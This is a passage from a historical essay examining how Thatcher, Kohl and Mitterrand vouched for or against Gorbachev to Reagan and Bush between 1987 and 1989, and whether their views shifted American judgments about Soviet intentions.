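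At the April meeting Shultz consulted the allies but left them very little choice. He told them that if they refused to abolish the shorter-range missiles, NATO would have to modernise its own. The most likely way to do so was to convert the Pershing II into a shorter-range weapon by removing one stage. Bonn could not accept this. For years it had answered Soviet complaints by insisting that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, and if engineers could shorten the missile's range so easily, people would ask whether they could lengthen it too.

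At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 June 1987, NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the worldwide elimination of American and Soviet land-based missiles in the shorter-range class. Brooks (1987), in *Mrs. Thatcher and NATO Deterrence*, a White House paper for Reagan, writes that "intensive consultations" led to the endorsement. The communiqué copied the West German coalition's compromise almost word for word, including its call for later talks on weapons with ranges under 500 kilometres. Britain and France had tried until the last hours to weaken that passage because they wanted a "firebreak", a point at which nuclear disarmament in Europe would stop. Genscher said that he had no plans for a third zero, as he had said about the second six months earlier, but they did not believe him.

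### Did agreement filter out mistakes?

Consultation improved the West's bargaining position in some ways. The Americans delayed their formal answer to Moscow until the allies had decided, and the Germans got their remaining worries written into a common policy. Each government found different faults in the proposal because of where its country lay. Shultz could not have got the same range of criticism from his own staff, because no American city lay within range of the weapons that frightened the Germans.

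The sixteen governments all agreed, but they did not decide independently. Thatcher had an election in June, and Kohl had state elections in May and a coalition partner who could bring down his government. Italy agreed once Britain had, which left Kohl with few allies, and he gave way too. As a result, fewer governments had been persuaded by the case for the treaty than supported it.

The allies relied heavily on the United States for information about Gorbachev. The smaller members learned most of what they knew about his talks with the Americans from American briefings. If they then told Washington that he seemed serious, they were partly repeating its own opinion, so their agreement should have added little to American confidence.

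The ministers did have some evidence that Washington had not supplied. At Reykjavik they exchanged impressions of their visits to Warsaw Pact countries, and Genscher could check American reports against Soviet ones. In October 1987 Zagladin described Shultz's latest Moscow talks to Genscher, who remarked that the account matched Shultz's almost exactly. Shultz and Zagladin had different reasons to slant their accounts, so their agreement was good evidence that both had described the talks accurately, but it could not show that Gorbachev meant to keep his side of the bargain.

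NATO could approve the treaty without settling that question, because inspectors would watch both sides destroy their missiles. Governments could vote for it whether they believed in Gorbachev or thought he was a fraud. We can therefore learn from the communiqué what the allies were prepared to sign, but very little about how far they trusted him.

The differences reappeared once the treaty was signed. At the NATO summit in March 1988, Mitterrand praised the treaty as a beginning. He urged the superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear arsenals and told West European critics to pay more attention to the imbalance in conventional forces. He also had a domestic reason to associate himself with a popular agreement, because a presidential election was weeks away. Meanwhile, Britain and the United States were pressing West Germany to accept new short-range weapons. This time Kohl and Genscher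 refused together, and the argument lasted until another summit in May 1989.

### Was Gorbachev dividing the alliance?

American officials had a particular reason to be wary of European enthusiasm because they suspected that Gorbachev was courting Western Europe to separate it from the United States. His toast to Mitterrand in July 1986 gave them some grounds for this suspicion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Presses Mitterrand on Talks*, he urged Europe "to speak more definitely and confidently on its own behalf" and blamed Washington for blocking an agreement on human contacts that the Europeans had been ready to accept. Mitterrand replied that it was time for Europeans to become "masters of their own destiny". Gorbachev also recalled Charles de Gaulle's visit to Moscow twenty years before, which de Gaulle had made to show his distance from Washington.

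The fear was still present when Reagan telephoned Mitterrand in December 1987 and said he thought their close consultation had made it clear to Gorbachev that he could not split the alliance. Consultation was therefore useful even if it improved no one's judgment. Allies who had all heard the same account from Washington were harder to play off against each other, but their opinions were also less independent.

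Gorbachev's courting of Europe was not good evidence that he was insincere, because a reformer who needed credits, technology and smaller military budgets would have done it, as would a deceiver trying to weaken NATO. Since he had a motive to impress the Europeans whatever he intended, Washington had more reason to examine their accounts of him than to condemn him.

Gorbachev did exploit divisions in the West when he found them. While Moscow ignored Kohl, it invited his rivals, and it took its suggestion about the Pershing IA to Genscher first. But many of the strains of 1987 had Western causes. Some French critics feared a "new Yalta", in which the superpowers would settle Europe's future without the Europeans. Kohl told a Hungarian visitor in May that he could not let either the Soviets or his American friends sell Germany out. He was reacting to an agreement that Reagan wanted, on terms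 the West had first proposed.

In October 1988 the argument turned to financial support for Gorbachev's reforms. Time reported that the Italians, and now the West Germans, were eager to help, while Washington and London preferred to wait. The difference was smaller than this suggests, because Thatcher had allowed British bankers to lend Moscow $1.7 billion with government backing and said she had decided that Gorbachev's success was in the West's interest.

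The critics Time quotes worried less that Gorbachev was lying than that he might change direction or lose control, or that a richer Soviet Union would use its strength against the West. Thierry de Montbrial, the director of a French institute of international relations, suggested that if the Soviets really needed help, the West should demand "the very highest price possible". That would also have been a useful test of Gorbachev's intentions, because a leader who planned to threaten Western Europe later would be more reluctant to give up tanks and missiles.

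## The allies and Bush in 1989, and how Thatcher lost her standing

Reagan left office in January 1989 believing in Gorbachev, but his successor, George Bush, was not yet convinced. After Reagan's visit to Red Square the year before, Bush had told a reporter that "the Cold War isn't over". The National Interest recounts that Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, now ordered a review of policy towards Moscow and ruled out an early summit, which he thought would only give Gorbachev a propaganda victory.

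The allies therefore had to start again with an administration that was harder to persuade. Scowcroft thought Gorbachev might be more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, because each of them had eventually done something aggressive that ended the West's wishful thinking, and Gorbachev had not. An official who reasoned this way could take praise for Gorbachev from Bonn or Paris as another sign that the Europeans were becoming less cautious.

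Bush also needed the allies for a different purpose than Reagan had. Reagan had never met Gorbachev when Thatcher reported to him in 1984. Bush had met Gorbachev several times, and he could see for himself that the INF treaty was in force and that Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. He was less sure whether it was worth meeting Gorbachev again before the two governments had an agreement to sign.

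Henry Kissinger was the first to offer himself as a go-between. He saw Gorbachev in Moscow on 17 January and reported that Scowcroft should send a private note through the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, adding that it "would be best if the outside envelope were from me". James Baker, the new secretary of state, underlined those words. Baker did not intend to share his job, and Kissinger's channel probably ended at that point.

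### Thatcher speaks for Bush in London

Gorbachev met Thatcher at Downing Street on 6 April, when the silence from Washington was making Moscow nervous. He told her that some people in the White House thought the success of his reforms would be bad for the West. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of Negotiations between M.S. Gorbachev and Prime Minister of Great Britain* (1989), he said that Baker had come home from Western Europe "on the verge of panic" because the Europeans were so ready to respond to Soviet invitations.

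Thatcher firmly contradicted Gorbachev and said that Bush would continue Reagan's policies, Braithwaite writes. This was more her hope than something she knew, since Bush was still reviewing those policies and Scowcroft thought Reagan had been too enthusiastic. Gorbachev was not reassured, and in his speeches at dinner that evening and at the Guildhall the next day he repeated his fear that "certain circles" were taking over the new president.

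Braithwaite describes what Thatcher told Gorbachev about Bush, but no report from her to Bush about Gorbachev. The views of hers that Bush publicly acknowledged that spring were about missiles. Gorbachev told the Politburo that Bush and Kohl both spoke "with a certain irony" about her ambition to become the leader of the West. If he was right, Bush was making light of Thatcher to Gorbachev while she was supposed to be explaining Gorbachev to Bush.

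Thatcher was still willing to confront Gorbachev. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1989*, she prepared and delivered harsh words to him about chemical weapons. Britain also expelled Soviet officials as spies that year. The foundation dates the expulsions to January, while Braithwaite describes a letter Thatcher sent about them on 19 May. Chernyaev asked why she had not warned her good friend Gorbachev during his visit, and Braithwaite admits there was no good answer.

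### The short-range missiles and the NATO summit

The alliance was still quarrelling over Lance, an ageing short-range nuclear missile based in West Germany. The Americans wanted to replace it, and Thatcher agreed. Kohl wanted immediate negotiations with Moscow on all such weapons. Scowcroft warned Bush that negotiations would create "almost irresistible pressures" to abolish them, according to the National Security Archive (2017).

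But the White House also had a strong reason to keep Kohl happy. In a memorandum of 20 March, Robert Blackwill, who handled European and Soviet affairs for Scowcroft, and his colleague Philip Zelikow wrote that the top American priority in Europe should be "the fate of the Federal Republic of Germany". Many people expected Kohl to lose his next election, and a Social Democratic government would have threatened both the new missile and NATO's unity. Bush replied that he had read the memorandum "with interest!"

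Mitterrand visited Bush at his family home in Kennebunkport, Maine, on 20 May. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989) for that afternoon, they discussed Lebanon, Cambodia and Israel, and mentioned Gorbachev only in passing. Mitterrand had telephoned Gorbachev, who agreed that Lebanon must remain independent. Mitterrand wondered whether Gorbachev "was saying this just to be nice", but said that Gorbachev seemed better disposed on the subject than he had thought. Mitterrand vouched for him carefully and on a small point, giving both his evidence and a reason to doubt it. He did not advise Bush to meet Gorbachev.

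Baker told reporters that Bush and Mitterrand had also discussed the coming NATO summit (*Text of Press Briefing by Secretary of State James Baker*, 1989). The two presidents answered questions together in Boston the next day, and one reporter said that Thatcher was unhappy with the terms Washington had offered Bonn (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Mitterrand of France*, 1989). Bush replied that he was in very close touch with her. Mitterrand denied being a mediator, although Bush praised him for trying to be "extraordinarily helpful".

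Another reporter asked Bush and Mitterrand whether they agreed with Bush's press secretary, who had called Gorbachev a "drugstore cowboy". Mitterrand said Gorbachev was "worth very much more than that". He was speaking in public, where Gorbachev could hear him, so Bush could learn little from the compliment. Bush said he welcomed Gorbachev's proposals but wanted to see them carried out, and he hoped people would forgive his caution.

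At the Brussels summit on 29 and 30 May, the allies put off the decision on a new missile. The National Security Archive counts the American campaign for the missile as a failure. The dispute was about weapons rather than Gorbachev's honesty, but it affected which allies Bush listened to. He had been willing to displease Thatcher to reach terms with Kohl.

### Kohl recommends each man to the other

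Gorbachev arrived in Bonn on 12 June. Kohl, who less than three years earlier had mentioned him alongside Goebbels, told him, "I like you as a person." He also tried to persuade Gorbachev to be patient with Bush.

The Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between M. S. Gorbachev and Chancellor of FRG* (1989) contains Kohl's case for Bush. Kohl said he had known Bush for a long time and considered him loyal, intellectual and more interested in Europe than Reagan had been. Bush needed time, he said, because he had no gift for television and had spent eight years in Reagan's shadow. Kohl also recalled that his first meeting with Reagan, a three-hour talk in 1979, had left him depressed by how little Reagan understood about Europe. Yet Gorbachev had later managed to reach an understanding with Reagan. This was a sensible warning against first impressions, though it applied equally to Kohl's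 good impression of Gorbachev.

Gorbachev complained to Kohl about several of Bush's recent speeches, which reminded him of Reagan's talk of a crusade against socialism. "Where is Bush genuine, and where is Bush rhetorical?" he asked. American officials had been asking the same thing about Gorbachev since 1985. Kohl said they would have to wait and see, but he was convinced there would be progress.

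Two days later Gorbachev made a more serious accusation, saying he had evidence that the National Security Council had a special group to discredit him and his reforms. Baker had denied this when Gorbachev asked him in Moscow. In the Wilson Center's *Conversation between M. S. Gorbachev and FRG Chancellor Helmut Kohl* (1989), Kohl said he had heard nothing of such a group. If it did exist, he did not think Bush had set it up, and perhaps it was meant to monitor events, not subvert them. Kohl admitted he had no inside knowledge, which made his reassurance more believable than a flat denial would have been.

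Kohl telephoned Bush on 15 June, the day after that conversation. Savranskaya (2018), in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation between George H.W. Bush and Helmut Kohl*, describes him as a "superpower matchmaker" who did nearly all the talking. Kohl was very positive about Gorbachev and urged Bush to deal with him directly. He also wanted Bush to signal his confidence, because Gorbachev greatly valued "personal chemistry".

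Kohl's information was fresh and first-hand, and he had once doubted Gorbachev. He also had his own reasons to want good relations with Moscow, including trade and an election in which a friendly Soviet leader could help him. His advice was mainly about how to handle Gorbachev, and it would have been useful even to a president who thought Gorbachev was bluffing.

### Mitterrand's two conversations

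Gorbachev went on to Paris, where Mitterrand told him on 5 July that Bush "has a very big drawback—he lacks original thinking altogether" (*Record of Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and François Mitterrand*, Savranskaya, Blanton and Zubok, 2010). He also said that Bush was a conservative who would follow a very moderate policy even if Congress did not restrain him. Moscow might have found this mildly comforting, since a president with no original ideas was unlikely to start an ideological campaign against the Soviet Union. But it gave Gorbachev no reason to think that Bush would respond to bold proposals.

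The next day Gorbachev complained that Bush, who was about to visit Poland, had called for Soviet troops to leave the country. He did not want anyone behaving "like an elephant in a china shop". Mitterrand said the remarks surprised him too. According to the *Record of Concluding Conversation between Mikhail Gorbachev and François Mitterrand*, he promised to raise the matter with Bush.

He kept his promise on 13 July, when Bush came to Paris after visiting Poland and Hungary. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1989) for that day, Mitterrand began by telling Bush that he had respected him and had confidence in him since before his election. Eight days earlier he had told Gorbachev that Bush had no original ideas. The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, but Bush and Gorbachev would each have judged Mitterrand's view of Bush differently if they had heard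 both.

Bush asked Mitterrand what he thought of Gorbachev. Mitterrand said Gorbachev was in more danger than ever, hated the course China had taken and was under constant pressure. He reported that Gorbachev had said he would not last a week if he withdrew Soviet troops as Bush had suggested. Bush saw the point and said perhaps he should talk to Gorbachev. Mitterrand agreed that they should meet.

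Bush then questioned whether a meeting would be worthwhile without an arms agreement, since there might be nothing concrete to do. Mitterrand replied that the important thing was for the superpowers to talk, and that Bush and Gorbachev could simply meet "as Presidents who had not yet met".

Mitterrand was less reliable on whether Gorbachev feared that the United States wanted his reforms to fail. When Bush asked him, Mitterrand said he did not think so. But Gorbachev had expressed that fear to Thatcher in April and to Kohl in June, and Bush told Mitterrand that he had heard it from Gorbachev himself in New York the previous December.

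### What the July letter owed to the allies

On his way home from Paris, Bush drafted a letter to Gorbachev proposing an informal meeting. The letter, dated 21 July, led to the Malta summit in December. The Wilson Center's *US Memorandums of Conversation, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev* (1989) records Bush telling Gorbachev at Malta that, while drafting it, he was "changing 180 degrees" on whether such a meeting was useful.

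The timing makes it reasonable to credit Mitterrand with some influence. On the afternoon of 13 July Bush was still raising objections. By 19 July his chief of staff, John Sununu, was predicting a meeting in December or January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buoyant Bush, Still Basking in Warmth of East Europe Reception, Returns Home* (1989). Bush spoke to Mitterrand after visiting Poland and Hungary, so those visits alone had not removed his doubts. The meeting Bush proposed also resembled the one Mitterrand had described, in which two presidents would get to know each other without negotiating a treaty.

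Bush himself gave a different explanation in his memoir, which *Bush and Gorbachev at Malta* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) quotes. He wrote that putting off a meeting was becoming dangerous because "Too much was happening in the East – I had seen it myself". General Jaruzelski in Poland and Miklós Németh in Hungary, both reform-minded communists, had pleaded with him to reach out to Gorbachev, because it would give them more room for reform at home. Bush, not Mitterrand, first suggested talking to Gorbachev, so he may have arrived in Paris already half persuaded and raised his objections to hear them answered.

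The case for Kohl's influence is weaker. He had given much the same advice five weeks earlier, and Bush did not act on it until after his own trip to Eastern Europe. Kohl's and Mitterrand's advice was also less independent than it looked. Both had just come from long talks with Gorbachev, who badly wanted a meeting, so they were partly passing on his wish to Bush.

The allies could do this much only because the superpowers were barely talking. On 20 July Jack Matlock, by then the American ambassador in Moscow, told Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev, "We have not met for several months." In the *Record of Conversation between Aleksandr Yakovlev and Jack Matlock*, Yakovlev also complains about Bush's remarks on Soviet troops in Poland. Mitterrand had taken the same complaint to Bush a week before, though Matlock could have delivered it sooner if Soviet officials had been meeting with him.

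### What Thatcher said in Moscow

By the summer the Soviet economy was in a mess, miners were on strike, and newspapers were discussing whether a coup could succeed. Soviet officials pressed Thatcher for a public gesture of support, and she stopped in Moscow on her way home from Tokyo.

Thatcher met Gorbachev on the morning of 23 September. When they began discussing Eastern Europe, she asked him to stop the note-taking. He agreed, but as soon as the meeting was over, Chernyaev wrote down what she had said. In the National Security Archive's translation, she says that "Britain and Western Europe are not interested in the unification of Germany". She told Gorbachev to disregard NATO's communiqué, which said otherwise. She said unification would change the post-war borders and might threaten Britain's security, and that she did not want the Warsaw Pact to break up either.

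Thatcher also said that the West would not interfere in Eastern Europe or push it to abandon communism, and that Bush took the same position. She said Bush had sent her a telegram in Tokyo asking her to tell Gorbachev that the United States would do nothing to threaten Soviet security.

Braithwaite writes that Thatcher wrongly attributed her whole position, including her opposition to unification, to Bush. Blanton and Savranskaya give the same impression by quoting the passage without the sentences about interference. But in Chernyaev's full note, the remark about Bush comes directly after those sentences, so she may have meant only that Bush would not interfere. That would match her description of the telegram.

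Even on this kinder reading, Thatcher misled Gorbachev. She had just told him that the West opposed unification, and she invoked the American president a few sentences later without saying he might disagree. Officials in Washington already saw the issue differently. In May Baker's adviser Robert Zoellick had called Germany "the real opportunity to get ahead of the curve" and worried that Gorbachev might seize on unification first. She could not honestly speak for "Western Europe" either, since West Germany was part of it.

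### How her own stake spoiled the message

Thatcher's judgment of Gorbachev had been useful to Washington because she would have suffered too if he was deceiving the West. But unlike Washington, she opposed German unification, because she feared that a united Germany would dominate Europe. She therefore had a reason to tell Gorbachev that everyone opposed it, whether or not they did.

Suppose Gorbachev thought there was a 50% chance that Bush opposed German unification. A neutral go-between might report opposition 90% of the time when it existed and 10% of the time when it did not, so such a report should raise his estimate to 90%. But if Thatcher's wishes led her to report opposition 60% of the time when it did not exist, her report should raise his estimate only to 60%, which would be too weak a basis for his German policy.

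Soviet officials quickly noticed her motive. In a diary entry of 9 October, quoted by Blanton and Savranskaya, Chernyaev wrote that she could not admit her views publicly in Britain or to her allies. He concluded that the West Europeans wanted to stop unification "with our hands". By December Soviet officials were saying that they would not do this work for the British and French.

Her request for secrecy should also have made Gorbachev cautious. With no official note, nobody in London or Washington could easily hold her to what she said, so she risked less by exaggerating. By telling him to ignore a NATO communiqué, she implied that Western governments signed statements they did not mean. This gave him a reason to doubt the assurances of Western sincerity that she had been giving him for five years.

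Thatcher's stake in the outcome also seems to have affected how she understood Gorbachev. In her memoirs she writes that he "confirmed that the Soviet Union did not want German reunification either", and that this strengthened her resolve. In Chernyaev's note, Gorbachev says only that she has "in general" stated the Soviet position correctly, then explains that the socialist countries should make their own decisions. He never mentions unification. She probably mistook a polite, general answer for confirmation that he opposed it.

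That afternoon Thatcher told Soviet television that Gorbachev was "strong, bold, vigorous". Some of her staff thought she had gone too far. Soviet officials had asked for such a gesture, so her praise was even weaker evidence of his sincerity than it had been in 1984, when she volunteered it.

Thatcher's loss of standing as a go-between did not mean that she had been wrong about Gorbachev, who did not cheat the people she had recommended him to. She lost it because in Moscow she vouched for a Western consensus that did not exist, and in Washington her hostility to German unification made her less useful to a president who was coming to accept it.

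Thatcher was too slow to change her position on German reunification. After the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, Gorbachev wrote to her in alarm, and she replied that reunification was not an immediate issue. She saw Bush on 24 November and sent Gorbachev the main points of their talk, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT letter to President Gorbachev*. By January 1990 she accepted that unification was inevitable, but soon afterwards she held a seminar on Germany. The leaked record made Germany sound like a continuing threat, and several participants called it biased. The seminar further damaged her credibility, unlike the 1983 seminar at Chequers, which had helped to widen her view of the Soviet Union.

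### Why Kohl took her place

Kohl had an even larger stake in Germany than Thatcher did, but Bush could accept his aims. He also had better access than she did. In June he and Gorbachev had agreed to telephone each other more often and to send personal envoys, Kohl's adviser Horst Teltschik and Chernyaev, instead of working through their ministries. Kohl also kept calling Bush, and the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1989) records a call on 23 October about Eastern Europe. In November Bush repeatedly asked Kohl for advice before Malta, and Kohl answered with a letter encouraging him to engage with Gorbachev on every subject.

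Kohl kept this position because he had become one of the people making the decisions, not because he was more candid than Thatcher, who could offer only her opinion and her contacts. In June Kohl had assured Gorbachev that he was doing nothing to destabilise East Germany. On 28 November he announced a ten-point plan that would lead towards a German confederation. Gorbachev complained at Malta that Kohl "does not act seriously and responsibly", but he could not settle Germany's future without him.

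Mitterrand disliked the prospect of unification too, and Chernyaev had heard him and other Europeans say that nobody wanted it. But he was more careful with Bush. That December, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *White House conversation record*, he told Bush that they should show understanding for what the Germans wanted, because "we are not going to go to war with Germany". When Kohl told Bush the same month that Britain was rather reticent about unification, Bush called that the understatement of the year.

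### When Bush and Gorbachev could ask each other

Even if Thatcher had handled Germany perfectly, she would have had less to do after Malta, because she could pass on Bush's good wishes but could not back them with a trade agreement. Gorbachev had asked Thatcher in April and Kohl in June whether people in Washington wanted his reforms to fail, and both could only say that they thought not. At Malta Bush told him in person that no serious people in the United States wanted this. He then offered to start trade negotiations immediately and to waive the Jackson-Vanik amendment, a law that denied the Soviet Union normal trading terms. Gorbachev replied that he had been hoping for specific steps to confirm Bush's support and had now heard some.

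Bush could also correct any impression left by the September meeting that he shared Thatcher's opposition to German reunification. The *Soviet Transcript of the Malta Summit, December 2-3, 1989* records him telling Gorbachev, "you cannot expect us not to approve of German reunification", though he promised to act with some reserve.

Gorbachev in turn corrected Bush, who had arrived expecting him to press for American troops to leave Europe. Gorbachev wanted them to stay because he thought they made the continent more stable. He had said so publicly several times, and three days before the summit a State Department intelligence memorandum predicted that he would probably say it again. Savranskaya and Blanton think its author drew on reports from people who had recently spoken to Gorbachev, including Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney. The allies had helped to inform Washington of Gorbachev's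 position, but Bush seems not to have absorbed it until he heard it from Gorbachev himself.

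## Did the allies change American judgments?

When reporters in Moscow asked Reagan in 1988 whether he could declare the Cold War over, he answered, "I think right now, of course." Thatcher had recommended Gorbachev to him three and a half years earlier. Her recommendation may have helped change his mind, but he might have reached the same view without it.

If an ally changed an American official's mind about Gorbachev, the official's opinion should have shifted soon after he heard the ally's view, and he should have mentioned the ally when he explained himself to colleagues. Officials who trusted the ally should also have shifted further than those who did not. This evidence would not prove that the ally caused the change, because Gorbachev did something new every few months, so almost any change of view came after both an ally's report and a Soviet act. Politicians also quote allies to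 win arguments after they have made up their own minds.

Influence of this kind can leave clear traces. In July 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told his cabinet not to give too much credence to unofficial reports about Germany. He said he had seen Nevile Henderson, his trusted ambassador in Berlin, whose account of the Nazi government's attitude "was not discouraging". Yarhi-Milo, who quotes the minutes, concludes that Henderson had influenced him. Chamberlain had repeated Henderson's opinion to colleagues and used it to discount other evidence. Henderson was badly wrong, so a validator can be influential even when mistaken.

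There is less evidence of Thatcher's influence. Reagan did not describe Gorbachev in his diary on the day of her report, and Shultz thought she had really come to talk about SDI. Carlucci discussed her opinion in 1987 mainly to decide how much of it to discount. Reagan gave her generous credit in 1990, but by then he knew how events had turned out.

### Brown's case and Braithwaite's

Brown makes the strongest case that the allies influenced American judgments. He starts with the divisions in Reagan's administration, where the State Department wanted dialogue, while Weinberger's Defense Department and the top of the CIA thought the changes in Moscow were little more than cosmetic. Some officials argued that Gorbachev's charm made him an especially dangerous enemy, because he was seducing the Europeans. They could easily have dismissed praise from other Europeans as evidence that his charm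 was working, but Thatcher was harder to dismiss because her anti-communism was as formidable as Reagan's. Reagan several times called her a "soulmate", and Brown writes that "when she spoke well of someone, he listened".

Brown also compares Thatcher with other British politicians. In Brown's account, Howe saw the same possibilities in Gorbachev, and Denis Healey, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, saw them even more clearly. But no other Conservative leader, let alone a Labour one, would have been as close to Reagan. The argument is convincing about who could best deliver the message, but showing that the message influenced Reagan would also require evidence of what he would have done if nobody had delivered it.

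In *Book Review*, Basha i Novosejt (2021) finds that Brown's *The Human Factor* implicitly ranks Thatcher second in importance, behind Gorbachev and ahead of Reagan, because she acted as a "bridge" to Washington. The reviewer also takes from the book that the Cold War was on track to end once Gorbachev came to power. If that is right, Thatcher's role as a go-between could have affected when and on what terms the Cold War ended, but probably not whether it did.

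Braithwaite calls Thatcher's role "significant but limited". He credits her with helping to reopen communications with Moscow when they were in difficulty, but points out that the American president and the German chancellor did the serious negotiating. He thinks she could modify American policy on arms control "only at the margins".

The best evidence that Thatcher could sway Reagan comes from after the Reykjavik summit. The New York Review of Books quotes Cradock's recollection that when Thatcher argued in Washington for keeping the nuclear deterrent, Reagan "readily took her points". Cradock was relieved but also disturbed, because it suggested to him that Reagan had not thought very hard about his original position. If so, other visitors may have been able to sway Reagan just as easily. Thatcher was urging caution about a bargain with Gorbachev on this occasion, so her success doesn't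 show whether Reagan accepted her good opinion of Gorbachev.

Brown and Braithwaite disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Braithwaite (2020), in *The Big Three who ended the Cold War*, a review of Brown's book, calls its arguments "plausible" and says that Gorbachev's 1984 visit to London "changed the dynamic of the Cold War". Brown mostly asks whether Thatcher helped to get East and West talking, while Braithwaite mostly asks whether she shaped the outcome of the talks. Brown's claim therefore depends on how much persuading Reagan needed before he would talk.

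### Reagan had already chosen to talk

Matlock dates Reagan's serious preparations for dialogue to early 1983, nearly two years before Thatcher met Gorbachev. When Brezhnev died in November 1982, Reagan went to the Soviet embassy to sign the condolence book, as a signal to the next leader. In January 1983 he signed a secret directive, NSDD-75, which made negotiation one of three elements of his Soviet policy, along with resistance to Soviet expansion abroad and pressure on the system inside the Soviet Union. That June he approved a statement to the Senate in which Shultz said only "direct dialogue and negotiation" could open the way to lasting peace.

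Reagan kept to this policy after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner that September. Weinberger urged him to cancel Shultz's meeting with Gromyko in Madrid and postpone the nuclear talks. Reagan was outraged, but he sided with Shultz. The meeting was little more than "a shouting match", but Matlock writes that from then on Reagan always ruled in favour of continuing the dialogue. When Thatcher went to Camp David fifteen months later, Shultz had already won the argument with Weinberger over whether to talk to Moscow.

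In his speech of 16 January 1984, Reagan compared two ordinary Soviet citizens, Ivan and Anya, with ordinary Americans and asked Moscow for "a better working relationship". Savranskaya (2014), in *Bringing Down the Walls*, writes that hardly anyone in Moscow noticed. Andropov was dying, so Reagan tried again with Chernenko. In his letters to Chernenko, Reagan acknowledged how much the Soviet Union had lost in fighting Hitler and that missile defences might look to Moscow like "space strike weapons".

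A conciliatory speech in an election year may be meant for voters, but voters could not read the secret directive or the letters. Matlock drafted both the speech and the language about Soviet fears, so he has some interest in making them sound important. But the documents are dated, so their timing does not depend on his memory.

Reagan made a similar appeal to Gromyko in September 1984, which he summarised a year later for Gromyko's successor, Shevardnadze. Matlock's office wrote up the later conversation, and the record is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (6)*. Reagan said he had told Gromyko that their systems would stay very different but that they had to compete in peace. He had added that neither country would ever let the other gain a military edge, but that if they were going to reduce suspicion and nuclear arms, "there will never be a better time".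 Reagan did not need anyone to vouch for Gromyko before making the offer, even though Gromyko was one of the least promising partners in Moscow.

Reagan would probably have invited Gorbachev whatever Thatcher had said. He had hoped to meet Andropov and then Chernenko, and complained to his wife that Soviet leaders "keep dying on me". His invitation to Gorbachev was dated 11 March 1985, the day Gorbachev became leader, and Bush carried it to Moscow. A first meeting also carried little risk because Reagan did not have to sign anything, so he could think it worth a few days of his time without believing Gorbachev was sincere.

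Thatcher may have contributed to the earlier turn. Savranskaya describes Reagan discussing the Soviets with Thatcher for hours between 1982 and 1984, and quotes his diary on "what it would take to get back into some kind of relationship". But Reagan was asking how to restore a relationship, so he had already decided that he wanted one.

### When Reagan changed his view of Soviet aims

For years Reagan wanted to talk to Soviet leaders while still thinking that they meant to expand their power. Yarhi-Milo sought to explain when and why leaders change such beliefs. She compared the Carter administration, Reagan's second term and the British government of the 1930s, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviews with former officials. For each case she checked whether opinions changed when the adversary's weapons or behaviour did. She then looked at the reasons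 people gave at the time, to avoid mistaking a coincidence for a cause.

While the agencies judged aims by weapons, she found, leaders noticed what was vivid to them, especially their own meetings, and interpreted it through what they already expected. Her findings on Reagan's second term look like this:

| | View of Soviet aims in 1985 | When it changed | Main evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | Expansionist | Gradually from 1987, decisively in spring 1988 | His meetings with Gorbachev, the INF treaty, Afghanistan, political reform |
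| Shultz | Hostile, but short of world domination | Gradually from 1987, decisively in spring 1988 | Much the same, plus his dealings with Shevardnadze |
| Weinberger | Expansionist | Never | Gorbachev's commitment to communism |
| National Intelligence Estimates | Hostile | Mid-1989 | Soviet military strength |

Reagan continued to express doubts about Soviet intentions after hearing Thatcher's report, which makes it less likely that the report transformed his opinion. In September 1985, nine months after he heard it, he told Shevardnadze, "we do not know if your government is serious" about arms control, though he may have been bargaining. But that December, after the Geneva summit, he said both privately and publicly that Gorbachev was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. In 1986 he still had "no illusions" about the Soviets' ultimate intentions.

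Reagan may still have taken Thatcher's advice seriously. At Camp David she had recommended Gorbachev only as someone worth negotiating with, so Reagan could have believed everything she said and still thought Moscow expansionist. *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2004), a Brookings review of Matlock's memoir, reports that Reagan assumed the new leader would be "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals" but was ready to test Thatcher's impression that one could do business with him. This was sensible, since Thatcher had spent only an afternoon with Gorbachev when she formed that impression. The review adds that Reagan "quickly" saw how revolutionary Gorbachev's goals were, which is hard to reconcile with what Reagan was still saying in 1986.

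Thatcher's letter of April 1987 is a better candidate for allied influence. She told Reagan that Gorbachev was determined to press ahead with reform, and within months Reagan was revising his view. But Gorbachev also accepted the American proposal on INF that year, and Yarhi-Milo considers this a major reason for the change. Kohl, whom Washington also trusted, was warning the Americans against Gorbachev at the time. If allied opinion had counted heavily with Reagan, Kohl's warnings should have slowed the change in his view, but there is little sign that they did. Reagan may have trusted Thatcher more, but more likely neither ally influenced him as much as his own observations of Gorbachev.

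By the spring of 1988, Soviet troops were starting to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev was proposing competitive elections with secret ballots, limits on terms of office, independent courts and freedom of speech. Matlock called these proposals "nothing short of revolutionary" by Soviet standards. They were much stronger evidence of his sincerity than anything an ally could say, because a leader who only wanted to charm the West would have been unwise to risk his party's hold on power.

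Reagan also took smaller concessions seriously. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits. Moscow gave up little by issuing them, but Reagan had asked for them personally and wrote that he was "seeing real deeds". Shultz came to trust Shevardnadze in a similar way. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told him privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, and Shultz believed it months before Gorbachev confirmed it in public.

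Yarhi-Milo quotes Matlock as saying that once Reagan and Shultz began meeting Gorbachev, "they relied on their personal impressions and personal instincts". She also cites psychologists who suggest that people give extra weight to what they have witnessed themselves. An ally's description is second-hand, so Thatcher's opinion probably mattered most to Reagan in the eleven months before he met Gorbachev himself at Geneva. Even then, he did not have to rely on her alone, because Bush and Shultz met Gorbachev in March 1985 and Reagan could easily ask them about him.

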